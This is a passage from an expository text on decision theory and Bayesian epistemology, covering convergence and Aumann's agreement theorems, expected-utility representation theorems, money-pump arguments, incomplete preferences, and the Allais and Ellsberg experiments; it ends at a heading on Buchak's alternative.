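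### Do different priors lead to the same place?

Subjectivists answer the worry about priors differently, by arguing that evidence will eventually make priors irrelevant. Suppose a coin is biased so that one side, either heads or tails, comes up two thirds of the time. Each tail doubles the odds in favour of a bias to tails, and each head halves them. Vera begins 99% confident of a bias to tails, and Will begins at 1%. After 20 tails and 10 heads, the odds have risen by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Vera is now almost certain, and Will has reached 91%.

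David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general version in 1962. If two people give probability zero to exactly the same events, each is certain that the largest difference between their credences about future events will shrink to zero as they see more of the same evidence. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem about hypotheses in a formal language. If the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds, a person can be certain that her credence in each hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

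The assumption about probability zero is strong. Someone who treats all sequences of tosses as equally likely is certain that tails will come up half the time in the long run. Under the infinite version of Carnap's prior, that outcome has probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to two people with these priors, and after a million tails in a row the first would still give the next tail a probability of 1/2. So the convergence theorems do not answer Hume's sceptic. Convergence is also certain only according to a person's own prior, and a critic of that prior has no reason to share that certainty.

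The theorems also put no limit on how long convergence can take. After nine tosses with six tails, Will would have reached only 7%, and if he had started at one in a billion, he would still be at about one in a million after 30 tosses. The problem is worse with emeralds, because "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict exactly the same observations until 2100, so nothing anyone sees before then can change the ratio between their probabilities.

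### Aumann's agreement theorem

People usually have different evidence as well as different priors. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) isolated the effect of the priors by considering two people who have the same prior but may have different evidence. He proved that if their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

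An example shows how strong this is. Somebody draws a ball at random from nine balls numbered 1 to 9, and Maya and Tom want to know whether the number is 3 or 4. It is in fact 1. Maya finds out only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the number, and Tom finds out only which of 1–4, 5–8 and 9 does. Maya's credence is therefore 1/3 and Tom's is 2/4, or 1/2. They take turns to announce their credences:

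1. Maya announces 1/3. She would have announced 0 for a number from 7 to 9, so both can now rule those out.
2. Tom announces 1/2. He would have announced 0 for 5 or 6, so the number must be from 1 to 4.
3. Maya announces 1/3 again. If the number were 4, she would now be certain of it, so the number must be from 1 to 3.
4. Tom announces 1/3.

Maya changed Tom's mind by repeating herself, and neither of them ever revealed their evidence.

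The proof starts with C, the set of possibilities left open by what is common knowledge. C divides into parts, one for each thing Maya might have learned. If her credence is common knowledge, it is the same number q in every part. P(A | C) is a weighted average of her credences in those parts, so it also equals q. By the same reasoning, Tom's credence r equals P(A | C). They have the same prior, so P(A | C) is the same number for both, and q = r.

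The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people with a common prior can very probably bring their estimates within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a gap of 0.1, that is around a hundred bits. But the time his simulation of such an exchange takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, which is a million for the same gap.

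Scientists who have argued for decades know one another's opinions well and still disagree. Some theorists conclude that they must have started from different priors, which would count against the idea that the same evidence always supports the same credence. Harvey Lederman argues in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that this doesn't follow, because Aumann's proof also assumes common knowledge of four facts: the two people have the same prior, update by conditionalization, learn only truths, and know what they know. Each must know these facts, know that the other knows them, and so on. Lederman constructs examples in which all four facts hold but one is not common knowledge, and the two people can then agree to disagree. Objectivists can therefore explain some public disagreements without giving up a shared prior.

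Computer proof has since made this kind of accounting more exact. In Lean, every assumption must appear in the statement of a theorem or follow from something that does. In 2026 Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang used Lean in *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "assumption accounting". Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, includes their project in an archive of completed formalizations. According to the project's code page, Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, the company's AxiomProver system wrote proofs of Aumann's theorem and a second theorem, and people tidied the proof of Aumann's theorem by hand. The second theorem replaces common knowledge with common p-belief, in which people need only be confident to degree p of the event, of one another's confidence, and so on.

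The press overstated the importance of this. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) reported that the system had flagged an assumption that Aumann stated but never proved. Kominers's colleagues told him that Aumann knew about it. The assumption left a gap in the written argument, but the Lean proof confirms that the theorem is true. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson asked what anyone had learned, since economists had known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A reader answered that the two people have to agree only on P(A | C). The last step of the proof above confirms this, so Maya and Tom could disagree about almost everything else.

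Other recent work weakens Aumann's assumptions. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) starts from conditional probabilities and derives an agreement theorem without a common prior. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) covers people who know one another's credences only roughly. For instance, if two people have a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that one's credence is between 0.2 and 0.4 and the other's is between 0.6 and 0.8.

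### Updating, and what the numbers mean

All these results assume that people conditionalize, and most of those who represent beliefs by probabilities accept that people should. But someone who began with Carnap's prior and then saw nine tails could decide that 10/11 had always been the wrong conditional credence, instead of adopting it as her new credence. Philosophers have answered with versions of the Dutch book and accuracy arguments that compare plans for responding to evidence. A person who plans to do anything but conditionalize does worse by her own standards.

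There is no comparable agreement about where to start, partly because people disagree about what a probability is. Carnap distinguished the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis from the long-run frequency of an event, and thought scientists needed both concepts. De Finetti thought probabilities were only the credences of particular people. If he was right, no prior for the cube factory is the correct one, although there may be facts about how its machine works. Kolmogorov's axioms fit support, credences and, mostly, frequencies, so they cannot be used to decide between these views. Statisticians who have to publish an answer anyway often repeat their analysis with several priors, and become cautious if the conclusion changes.

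## How does expected utility follow from a few axioms about preference?

Pascal and Fermat divided the stakes of an unfinished game by expected value, the average of the possible winnings weighted by their chances. In 1713 the Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli found a game for which this rule gives an absurd price. In the version that became standard, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 ducats on the second, 4 on the third, and so on. The prizes double as the chances halve, so every possible ending adds half a ducat to the expected value:

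½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum grows without limit, so the player should be willing to pay any price. Nicolaus pointed out that any reasonable person would gladly sell the chance for 20 ducats.

His cousin Daniel published an answer in the journal of the St Petersburg academy in 1738, which is how the St Petersburg game got its name. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954, English translation) argues that people should average the *utility* of the prizes to them rather than the prizes themselves. A pauper with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats might sensibly sell it for 9,000, and a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. Daniel assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's existing wealth, so utility is the logarithm of wealth and each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of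 utility. By this measure the game is worth 2 ducats to someone who owns nothing, about 3 to someone with 10 ducats and about 6 to someone with 1,000.

The theory also explained why insurance can benefit both sides. Suppose five ships in a hundred sink, and a merchant can pay 800 rubles to insure a cargo worth 10,000, although the average loss is 500. On Bernoulli's assumption, the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than about 14,243 rubles should sell it.

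Bernoulli called his assumption of logarithmic utility "highly probable" and admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs exactly 2,000 more ducats to buy his freedom. The Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer had already proposed two other curves in 1728. If money above about 17 million ducats adds nothing, the game is worth 13 ducats, and if utility is the square root of the prize, it is worth just under 3. Nobody had a way to measure which curve was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that larger prizes bring the paradox back even with logarithmic utility. If each prize is the square of the one before (2, 4, 16, 256 and so on), the logarithms double each time, and the average utility is again infinite.

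Bernoulli also gave no argument for his rule that people should judge a gamble by its average utility. Someone who takes a gamble only once gets a single outcome rather than the average, and might reasonably care more about the worst case.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern dealt with both problems in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which appeared in 1944, with a proof added in 1947. They started from a person's preferences and derived the utilities and the averaging rule together. Their objects of preference are lotteries, which give various outcomes with known chances. Write X ≽ Y if a person likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y if she strictly prefers X, and X ~ Y if she is indifferent. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, states the axioms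 as follows:

- **Completeness.** For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- **Transitivity.** If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- **Independence.** If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z.
- **Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

Independence means that a part shared by two lotteries doesn't affect which one you should prefer. If you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer "tea if the coin lands heads, toast if tails" to "coffee if heads, toast if tails". Continuity means that nothing is infinitely better or worse than anything else. Someone who prefers a dollar to a penny and a penny to death must accept some tiny risk of death for the chance of a dollar instead of a penny. People take this kind of risk when they cross a road to get something worth less than a dollar.

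The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that

X ≽ Y if and only if EU(X) ≥ EU(Y),

where EU(X) is the average of u over the outcomes of X, weighted by their chances. A second function v does the same job if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a > 0 and b. A result of this kind, which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain axioms can be described as maximizing some quantity, is a representation theorem.

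### Building the scale

Suppose Ines prefers a day at the sea to a day at a museum, and a day at the museum to a day at home. Peterson's *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem* builds the utilities from the best and worst outcomes, so the sea gets utility 1 and home gets 0. To find the museum's utility, we offer Ines a choice between a guaranteed day there and a gamble that gives her the sea with probability q and home with probability 1 − q. She prefers the museum when q is near 0 and the gamble when q is near 1.

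She must be indifferent at the changeover point. If she still strictly preferred the museum there, then by continuity she would still prefer it if we slightly raised the chance of the sea, so the changeover would come later than we supposed. If she strictly preferred the gamble there, the changeover would come earlier, by the same reasoning. By completeness, the only remaining possibility is indifference. If the changeover comes at q = 0.6, the museum has utility 0.6.

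Now suppose she has to choose between two tickets:

| | Sea | Museum | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Blue ticket | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The axioms imply that we can replace the museum in each ticket with the gamble she likes equally well. The red ticket then gives the sea with a chance of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50, and the blue ticket with a chance of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Otherwise she stays at home. The two tickets now differ only in 4% of cases, where blue gives the sea and red gives home, so by independence she prefers blue. The figures 0.50 and 0.54 are the expected utilities of the two tickets, so Ines prefers the ticket with the higher expected utility, even though nobody told her to average anything.

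The same example explains the uniqueness clause. If we had given home 10 and the sea 60, we would have to give the museum 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 40 to preserve her indifference. We can choose only the zero and the unit freely, as with temperature. The museum is still 60% of the way from home to the sea, but it is meaningless to call the sea twice as good as something else, because that ratio depends on where we put the zero. We also can't add Ines's utilities to another person's without some way to match the two scales, which is an important problem in the theory of collective choice.

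The proof implicitly treats a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles as equivalent to a simple gamble with the same overall chances of each final prize. UBC's *Utility Theory* makes this a separate axiom, called decomposability. A gambler who enjoys the suspense of an extra spin of the wheel violates this axiom, unless we count the suspense as part of the outcome.

The proof itself is not in doubt. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to verify that the axioms are necessary and sufficient. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used Lean to check the existence and uniqueness of the utility function.

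Bernoulli's game leads to a violation of continuity if its prizes are in units of utility. The game then has infinite value, so it is better than any amount of money. A one-in-a-million chance of playing it is just as good, because a millionth of an infinite value is still infinite. Continuity requires that some chance of playing be small enough to be worse than a certain 100 ducats, but none is. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational person's utilities must have an upper limit. But many versions of the theorem cover only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, and their axioms do not require a limit or settle what the game is worth.

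### Savage's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the chances as given, as they are in roulette. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived both credences and utilities from preferences, as Ramsey had sketched in 1926. The options in Savage's theory are acts, and each act has a definite outcome in each possible state of the world.

We can measure how confident people are by which bets they prefer. Suppose Ines would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it doesn't. Then she is more confident of rain than of dry weather. To get a number, we can compare rain with ten tosses of a coin, which have 1,024 possible sequences. Suppose she is equally willing to bet on each sequence. If she would rather bet on rain than on getting any one of 716 chosen sequences, but has the opposite preference when there are 717, her credence in rain is about 70%. More tosses would give a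 more precise number.

For this to work, her preferences must be complete and transitive and meet several other conditions. The most important is the sure-thing principle, which serves as the independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcomes whenever it stays dry, her preference between them must depend only on their outcomes if it rains. Her preference about which of two events to bet on must not depend on the size of the prize, and she must be able to divide the states into events as improbable as we like. Savage proved that a person who meets all his conditions ranks acts by expected utility, and that her preferences determine a unique set of credences and a utility scale that is unique except for its zero and unit.

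Deriving a single set of credences from preferences depends on assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state. A farmer may be indifferent between getting $100 if there is a drought and getting $100 if there isn't. Her indifference could mean that she thinks the two equally likely and values money the same in both. It would also fit her giving drought a probability of only 1/3 and valuing money twice as much in a drought, because the two bets would still be equally good to her (1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1).

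Savage's proof also uses preferences among impossible acts, such as one that leads to a sunny picnic even in states where it rains all day. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these in a theory that treats acts, states and outcomes all as propositions. People rank the propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied a representation theorem for the theory in the 1960s. Its drawback is that a person's preferences usually fit more than one set of credences.

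### Money pumps

As with probability, the argument needs the premise that a rational person satisfies the axioms. The best-known defense of this premise is the money pump argument, which resembles the Dutch book argument. A money pump is a series of trades in which a person pays for something she could have kept for free.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an academic who has three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the better title outweighs a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot more money. He starts with contract A, and the dean lets him switch to C, then to B, then back to A, for $20 each time. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the same trades.

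An academic who knew the dean's plan could avoid this. He would foresee that if he accepted B, he would then pay to get A back and end up with A, $60 poorer. He would rather have C and be $20 poorer, so he would stop at C.

The dean can do better by asking for the money first. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) devised such a scheme in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The dean offers to let the academic keep contract A for $20. If he refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and if he refuses that, to swap A for C. Reasoning backwards, the academic sees that he would take C over A at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A with $20 less. If having A rather than B is worth more than $20 to him, he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing every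 offer.

It doesn't matter that deans rarely behave like this, because Gustafsson assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational can't depend on whether they happen to meet an exploiter. He gives similar arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he finds only "almost a money-pump argument".

### Must preferences be complete?

Theorists have doubted completeness more than any other axiom. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about it themselves, and Aumann found it hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) develops a theory that does without it.

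People can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent, even if they end up choosing one. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, as it would with one of two identical piles of cash. But you may still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. No single utility function can represent it, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg plus a dollar.

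Savage dealt with the difficulty by working with the relation "is not preferred to", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) recounts. That makes completeness almost automatic, but transitivity can then fail for someone with gaps in their preferences. The egg plus a dollar is not preferred to the album, and the album is not preferred to the egg, yet the egg plus a dollar is preferred to the egg.

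Another way to represent gaps in preference is to use a set of utility functions, and to count X as better than Y only if every function in the set gives X a higher expected utility. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that preferences that meet the other standard axioms can be represented this way under fairly general conditions. Aumann had worked on the same problem earlier, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, and his 1964 correction to that paper reported that one of its theorems was false without stronger assumptions.

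Are people with gaps open to exploitation? Suppose you own the egg, and someone offers you the album for it, and then offers you the egg back in exchange for the album and a dollar. You have no preference against either trade, so you might make both and lose a dollar. But you might also stop at the album, so this scheme does not force a loss. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer one, in which you know all the offers in advance:

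1. Pay $1 to keep the egg and end the matter.
2. If you refuse, pay $2 to keep the egg and end the matter.
3. If you refuse again, swap the egg for the album.
4. If you refuse that too, swap the egg for the album and pay $1, or else keep the egg.

You might accept or refuse the last offer. If you refuse the album at offer 3, you could therefore end up with the album minus a dollar, but not with anything you prefer to the album, so a cautious person takes the album. At offer 2, you might then pay the $2 or go on to get the album. This means that refusing offer 1 could cost you $2 instead of $1, and could not get you anything you prefer to the egg minus a dollar. So you pay the dollar, although you could have kept the egg for nothing.

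Thornley replies that you can protect yourself by never choosing anything you like less than an option you have already turned down. If you have refused to pay $1, you won't pay $2, and if you have refused the album, you won't pay a dollar for it. You can then turn down every offer and keep the egg. This policy never requires you to act against a preference, because it only settles choices that your preferences leave open. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turned this idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proved that people who follow it avoid such losses, even under uncertainty.

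Gustafsson assumes that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what you can still get. An option you gave up earlier is a sunk cost and should not count. That is good advice for someone who would otherwise keep spending money on a failing project. It is less persuasive here, because a person who ignores the option she refused can only pick arbitrarily, and she loses nothing by taking it into account. The argument for completeness therefore seems weaker than the one against cycles, where the academic's own preferences lead him to pay at each step.

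*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes, independence conflicts with the plausible principle that if you prefer one lottery to another, you must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose one of your utility functions counts apples, the other counts oranges, and you prefer one option to another only when it is better on both. A lottery that gives either three apples or three oranges, with equal chances, averages 1.5 of each, so you prefer it to getting one apple and one orange for sure. But you prefer neither three apples nor three oranges to one of each, so your preferences violate the principle.

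The dispute matters in practice because some AI researchers had argued that any sufficiently advanced AI agent would have to maximize expected utility or be open to exploitation. Thornley points out that no theorem establishes this, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve exploitation and money-pump arguments depend on premises that may be false. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the researcher John Wentworth objected that once an agent has settled on a plan under Petersen's rule, it will behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the same agent might choose differently if offered the same options again.

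### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms do not specify what a person should want. Collins notes in *Rationality* that completeness and transitivity allow a person to prefer less money to more, or to like only sums divisible by seven. The other two axioms allow this as well, and both a saint's preferences and a murderer's can satisfy all four.

The axioms also do not show that utility is a feeling or a motive. For Bernoulli, utility was the benefit a person gets from money. In the modern theory, the museum's 0.6 records only which gamble Ines finds equally attractive. We worked out the utilities from her preferences, so the blue ticket's higher utility is not the reason she prefers it. If she turned down a fair bet, we could not tell from the theorem whether she gets less satisfaction from each extra dollar or simply dislikes risk.

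Even the averaging is partly a feature of how we describe people's choices. Bernoulli showed that his rule can also be stated as multiplying the possible fortunes together and taking a root. Someone with 100 ducats who stakes 50 on a fair coin will have either 50 or 150, and the square root of 50 × 150 is about 87, so the bet is as bad as losing about 13 ducats. Averaging the logarithms of the two fortunes gives the same answer. A gambler's choices could always fit both formulas without the gambler having either in mind.

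Finally, the theorem does not determine what counts as one outcome. Suppose a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home is a single outcome. But he may say that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering and not when he could have gone to Rome. If these are different outcomes, the cycle disappears. The academic could likewise say that he prefers B to "contract A with $20 less, when I could have kept A for free", and refuse to pay the dean.

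Without a limit on such redescriptions, almost any behaviour would fit the axioms. Gustafsson limits them by treating two outcomes as different only when it can be rational to prefer one to the other. By that standard, cowardice may make two outcomes different, but a mere change in the list of alternatives does not. Applying the standard requires a judgment about what people can reasonably care about, which the axioms don't supply. The same question arises over the choices that Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg used against the theory, since some defenders explain them by adding regret to the outcomes.

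## Did experiments refute expected-utility theory?

In May 1952 economists and statisticians met in Paris to discuss choice under risk, and Savage presented a draft of his theory. The French economist Maurice Allais opposed it, and that spring he began to circulate a pair of choices that later became the best-known evidence against expected utility. Mongin (2018), in *The Allais Paradox*, sets them out in millions of francs, when 100 million was worth nearly $300,000. The first choice is between A and B:

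- A: 100 for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of 500, an 89% chance of 100, and a 1% chance of nothing.

The second is between C and D:

- C: an 11% chance of 100, and otherwise nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of 500, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A, because they would hate to lose a certain fortune, and D, because 10% and 11% are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both choices. If A has a higher expected utility than B, then

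u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(100) from both sides gives

0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0).

If D has a higher expected utility than C, then

0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 u(0) gives the first result with the inequality reversed.

To see the conflict with independence, suppose that someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

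| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other eleven tickets, A and C pay 100 for certain, while B and D give a gamble, L, with a 10/11 chance of 500. By independence, someone who prefers 100 to L should choose A and C, and someone who prefers L should choose B and D.

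This derivation also relies on decomposability, the assumption that only the overall chances of the final prizes matter. Mongin points out that we cannot tell from the choices alone which of the two assumptions people reject. Most theorists have blamed independence, partly because that makes it easier to build an alternative theory.

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and reported in 1979 that 46% of the answers to this problem violated the theory. In the experiments from the 1960s and 1970s that Mongin reviews, the rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had chosen their sums carefully, found the highest rate, and the others were at most 42%. Most violators chose A and D and few chose B and C, an imbalance that carelessness alone would not obviously produce.

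### Ellsberg's urn

Allais's choices have known chances, so they test the theory of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In 1961 Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, revived the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risks that people can measure and uncertainties that they cannot. One of his examples is an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays $100 if it wins:

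| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In each case they choose the bet whose chances they know, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for "black or yellow". The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the sure-thing principle requires people to ignore that outcome when choosing between them. The two pairs are otherwise identical, so someone who bets on red should also bet on "red or yellow".

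No set of credences can explain the pattern either. Preferring red to black implies P(red) > P(black). The other preference implies P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). Changing the utilities does not help, because the only outcomes are $100 and nothing.

One way to allow both preferences is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of credences and judge each bet by the least favourable member of the set. The probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, so the worst-case chance of winning a bet on black is 0, compared with 1/3 for red. For "red or yellow" it is 1/3, compared with 2/3 for "black or yellow". Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for this rule in 1989. Later, with Andrew Postlewaite, they argued that a theory of rational belief should distinguish well-founded assessments from arbitrary ones. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy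 Savage's Axioms?* treats the Bayesian approach as one useful method among many. In Savage's theory, a credence of 1/3 in black affects choices in the same way as a credence of 1/3 in red, although only the credence in red is based on a count of the balls.

### Prospect theory

Expected-utility theory is false as a general description of how people choose, and by the 1980s many economists who studied choice had begun to develop replacements. The most influential was prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. They also replace probabilities with decision weights, which exaggerate small chances and give extra weight to outcomes that are certain.

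Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais problem shows how the weights work. The first choice was between 2,400 in Israeli currency for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500. In a 1992 revision of the theory, they fitted a formula to the choices of a small group of graduate students. The formula gives a 99% chance a weight of about 0.912, a 34% chance about 0.339 and a 33% chance about 0.334. The last percentage point before certainty therefore adds nearly 9 points of weight, while the step from 33% to 34% adds only half a point.

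If 2,400 has a value of 1, the same formula gives 2,500 a value of about 1.037. The first gamble is worth 0.912 + 0.334 × 0.037, or about 0.924, which is less than the value of 1 for a certain 2,400. In the second choice, the larger prize is worth 0.334 × 1.037, or about 0.346, and the smaller one is worth 0.339. The theory therefore predicts that people will choose the safe option first and the larger prize second, and 61% of the subjects did both.

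In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put the questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries. They reproduced the original result for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker. The Allais pattern is less reliable. When researchers at the University of Osnabrück gave 147 people a version with real payments, 41% violated the sure-thing principle at first, but these violations were split about evenly between Allais's direction and the opposite one.

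### Savage's correction

Savage also chose A and D when Allais first put such choices to him. He later laid out the problem as a table of tickets and decided that tickets 12–100 were irrelevant to either choice. Since he still preferred the certain prize on the other eleven, he switched from D to C, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error." On this view, choosing A and D is like the base-rate fallacy, a common mistake that people want to avoid once they understand it.

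Allais did not accept this, and Mongin argues that later economists misread him by taking the paradox as a finding about real people. Allais was interested in the "rational man" and thought that a prudent, rational person could choose A and D after full reflection. He proposed to test this by asking people he had reason to consider rational, who were mostly decision theorists and his own students. This was a poor sample, but Savage's defence also depends on what people would think after reflection, and psychologists and economists have since tried to test that.

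### Experiments that let people change their minds

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran an early test with businesspeople, published in 1968. After they chose, he showed them two written answers, supposedly from other subjects. In one, the argument for choosing B and D was independence; in the other, the argument for choosing A and D was the attraction of certainty. Each subject said which answer was better and why, and later discussed the choices with MacCrimmon in person. Subjects moved toward independence in these interviews, though it is hard to tell whether they understood the axiom better or were deferring to MacCrimmon, who was explaining it.

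In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky left out the interview. They gave 29 students Allais's problem, showed each student an argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Seventeen ended up making Allais's choices. But when other students rated the arguments before choosing, their choices conflicted sharply with their ratings, and Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion.

The Osnabrück experiment used the same design. Savage's argument persuaded 32 of the 60 people who had violated the principle, and Allais's persuaded 31 of the 87 who had respected it. The overall rate of violation stayed at about 41%, but 50 people now violated the principle in the direction Allais defended and 11 in the opposite direction, which nobody defends. Most of the violations in the opposite direction had disappeared after reflection, while those in Allais's direction had increased.

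In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them, without saying which lotteries would be involved. The rules included six standard axioms and the opposite of each. Of the 110, 83% chose independence and 14% chose its opposite. The subjects then chose between lotteries themselves, and 75% of those who had chosen independence violated it at least once. Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out each conflict and let the subjects change their lottery choices, drop the rule or do nothing. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and dropped the axiom in 13%.

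The figures for independence alone are weaker. Subjects changed their lottery choices in 34% of cases, dropped the axiom in 16% and left the conflict in place in 47%. In an online version with 500 people, subjects revised their lottery choices to fit a rule they had chosen in 31% of cases, whether that rule was independence or its opposite. It is hard to attribute these revisions to the appeal of independence when people made them just as often to satisfy an absurd rule. People with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to change their lottery choices to fit the axiom than to drop it, while those with above-average scores did both about equally often.

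*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. It found that people revised more often in favour of an axiom than of its opposite in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the principle that removing an option you did not choose should not change your choice. For independence, it found no evidence that people saw their violations as mistakes.

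Whether people endorse the axioms also depends a great deal on how they are presented. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, left out the absurd opposites, which might make any normal axiom look good, and showed people what each lottery would pay on every ticket. They did not test full independence, but one of their four axioms was branch independence, which forbids reversing a preference between two lotteries when a prize common to both changes. Choosing A and D violates this axiom. Only 40% of their 237 subjects endorsed it at the start, compared with 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's.

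Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person later corrected it and endorsed the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the axiom. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. Their display may make regret easier to imagine, since people can see that a ticket paying nothing under one option would have paid well under the other. But they got similar results when they described the same lotteries in words.

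So Savage was too optimistic if he thought everyone who understood the sure-thing principle would want to follow it, but this does not prove the principle wrong. The psychologist Jonathan Baron objects to basing a normative theory on such evidence at all, because the theory is supposed to be a standard for detecting errors. But the theorem itself does not show why a rational person must accept independence. Defenders of independence have often argued from how compelling it seems, and that argument is weaker if many careful people do not find it compelling.

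Decision theory is therefore a partial exception to the rule that these fields advanced without experiments. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem without experiments, and no experiment could refute it. But observation changed the theory of how people choose, and it now provides some, though not decisive, evidence about the premise that links the theorem to how people should choose.

### Buchak's alternative

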